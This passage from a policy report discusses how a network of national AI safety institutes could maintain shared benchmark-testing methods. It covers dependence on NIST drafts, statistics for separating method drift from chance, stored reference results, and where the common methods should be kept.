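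The version it cites, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is a first public draft that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. If work on the draft stopped, evaluators could still follow most of the guidance at first. The detailed parts would go out of date soonest, because companies keep adding settings. A broken link to the NIST text would do more immediate damage, because several sections only briefly summarize what that text explains.

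NIST could also keep updating the document but change it in ways the other members dislike. NIST has said that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. That is normal for a national agency, but it is a reason for the other members not to adopt every future version automatically.

There is no sign that the Americans are about to stop. On 24 November 2026 they asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), issued under the name CAISSI, apparently CAISI's new name. The members should still store the draft they relied on, copy the essential passages into their own text with permission, and decide separately whether to adopt each new version. They should do the same with AISI's articles on getting the best performance from a model, which the guidance also relies on, to reduce their dependence on London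 as well as Washington.

### How to tell drift from chance

A test score is an estimate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the Canadian institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The model's score on similar questions would probably be between 74% and 89%, so another model that got 87 right may be no better.

The same reasoning applies to two institutes that test one model. Suppose its true score is 60% and each institute asks 400 questions. If the two runs are independent samples, then:

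Typical error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) = 2.4 percentage points

Typical error of the gap = √2 × 2.4 = 3.5 points

95% range for the gap = ±1.96 × 3.5 = ±6.8 points

The institutes could differ by about 7 points even if they used identical methods. If each followed the guidance and kept only a quarter of its questions for the final score, the range would double to almost 14 points. A comparison of methods should therefore use all the questions, with settings fixed in advance so that nobody needs to tune them.

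Pairing the results narrows the range a great deal. When both institutes ask the same 400 questions, the hard ones are hard for both, and the gap between their scores depends only on the questions where their results differ. If *d* is the share of such questions, the 95% range is ±1.96 × √(*d* ÷ 400).

| Questions with different results | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|
| 192 (48%, as in two unrelated samples) | ±6.8 points |
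| 80 (20%) | ±4.4 points |
| 40 (10%) | ±3.1 points |
| 20 (5%) | ±2.2 points |

Comparing two institutes' results question by question can reveal a difference in methods that their overall scores don't show. Suppose a model scores 60% at one institute and 56% at the other, a gap that would be no cause for concern if the scores were treated as separate samples. The results differ on 40 questions, of which the model got 28 right only at the first institute and 12 right only at the second. If only chance were at work, the split should be close to 20–20, and one at least as uneven as 28–12 would occur less than 2% of the time, so the methods have probably drifted.

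In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, a statistical method for larger comparisons. It often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and NIST demonstrated it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

A gap within the range doesn't prove that two methods are the same. If the results differ on 40 questions, a real drift of two points would usually go unnoticed. False alarms are also common when many institutes compare results. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The easiest remedy is to repeat a suspicious run before starting an investigation.

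### Storing and repeating reference results

A reference result is a stored test result, with its full settings, that other institutes can reproduce to check whether their methods still agree. The members could create a set of these results now, while they are all still taking part.

1. **Publish the settings.** Each institute lists the prompt, sampling settings, tools, text limit, number of attempts, software version and scoring rules. Where a model did the judging, the list also names its version and gives its instructions.
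2. **Fix a model.** The members choose an open-weight model, and each keeps its own copy of the file. They need one that scores neither near zero nor near 100%, so that a change in either direction would show.
3. **Store the results question by question.** An average alone can't support the paired comparison. The stored record should include the model's complete answers, from about five attempts at each question.
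4. **Repeat the test.** Every institute runs it twice a year and whenever it changes its software or scoring.
5. **Investigate gaps larger than chance.** If a second run confirms the gap, each institute marks the other's stored answers. If their marks differ, the scoring has drifted. If the marks agree, the cause lies in the prompt, the settings or the computing.

Public questions are good enough for this because a model that never changes can't learn questions that leak after its release. They would be a poor way to test a new model.

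The judge has to stay fixed as well, so it should be another open-weight model. The developer of a closed judge could retire it, and then nobody could reproduce the old results. The members should also store several hundred answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili that people have marked. If Kenya left, the others could still use its markers' verdicts to check a new judge, though those verdicts would gradually become less useful as models' writing changed.

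An old reference model eventually becomes too weak to test the newest tools. The members should add a new one each year and run both for a while, so that their results overlap. A former member can take part without rejoining, because it needs only the public files and somewhere to post its results.

### Where to keep the methods

The quickest option is to have a single institute maintain the shared testing methods. NIST and AISI both have staff who write and test such guidance, and neither has to wait for ten governments to agree. But the methods would then depend on one country's budget and priorities.

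An international standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would be much more stable. Its members are national standards organisations, and the American one is private, so American participation wouldn't end if the US government left the Network. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. The Network's members finished their July guidance seven months after they met in San Diego, and even that may be slow for a field in which test methods change every few months.

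The Network is the best place to keep the common testing methods for now. All ten members have already agreed on the text, and it can survive the withdrawal of any one of them if somebody is responsible for it. Two editors from different countries should keep the current version, the stored American draft and the reference results, and either should be able to publish a correction alone. Australia and Japan would be reasonable choices because both repeated part of the early 2025 tests to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The parts that change slowly, such as definitions and the format for reporting settings, could move to ISO later.

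### Whether common methods spread common errors

If every institute uses the same questions and code, they all repeat any mistakes in them. In July 2025 one Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The testers found the error by reading the agents' records. Comparing scores between institutes could not have exposed it, because they all had the same faulty task.

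The pilot is even better evidence for the objection. The institutes found the scoring problem on GSM8K only because they worked separately and got different results. With one shared program, all three might have reported a score several points too low and taken their agreement as confirmation. ISED adds that overly rigid methods may encourage developers to game the tests.

But the institutes could trace the problem only because they had recorded their choices and could compare them. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid using identical code everywhere, but not to stop publishing settings or repeating reference tests.

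In each exercise, most institutes should use the common method while at least one writes its own scoring code or changes the prompt. France and South Korea did something like this in July 2025, when France tried a different model and new instructions for the judge, and South Korea varied the temperature and model size. Varying the method takes extra staff time, and small institutes shouldn't have to do it. An institute that has left the Network could be especially useful, because its methods will have changed independently. If it still repeats the reference tests, the others can tell how far its methods have diverged and learn from the results that still differ.
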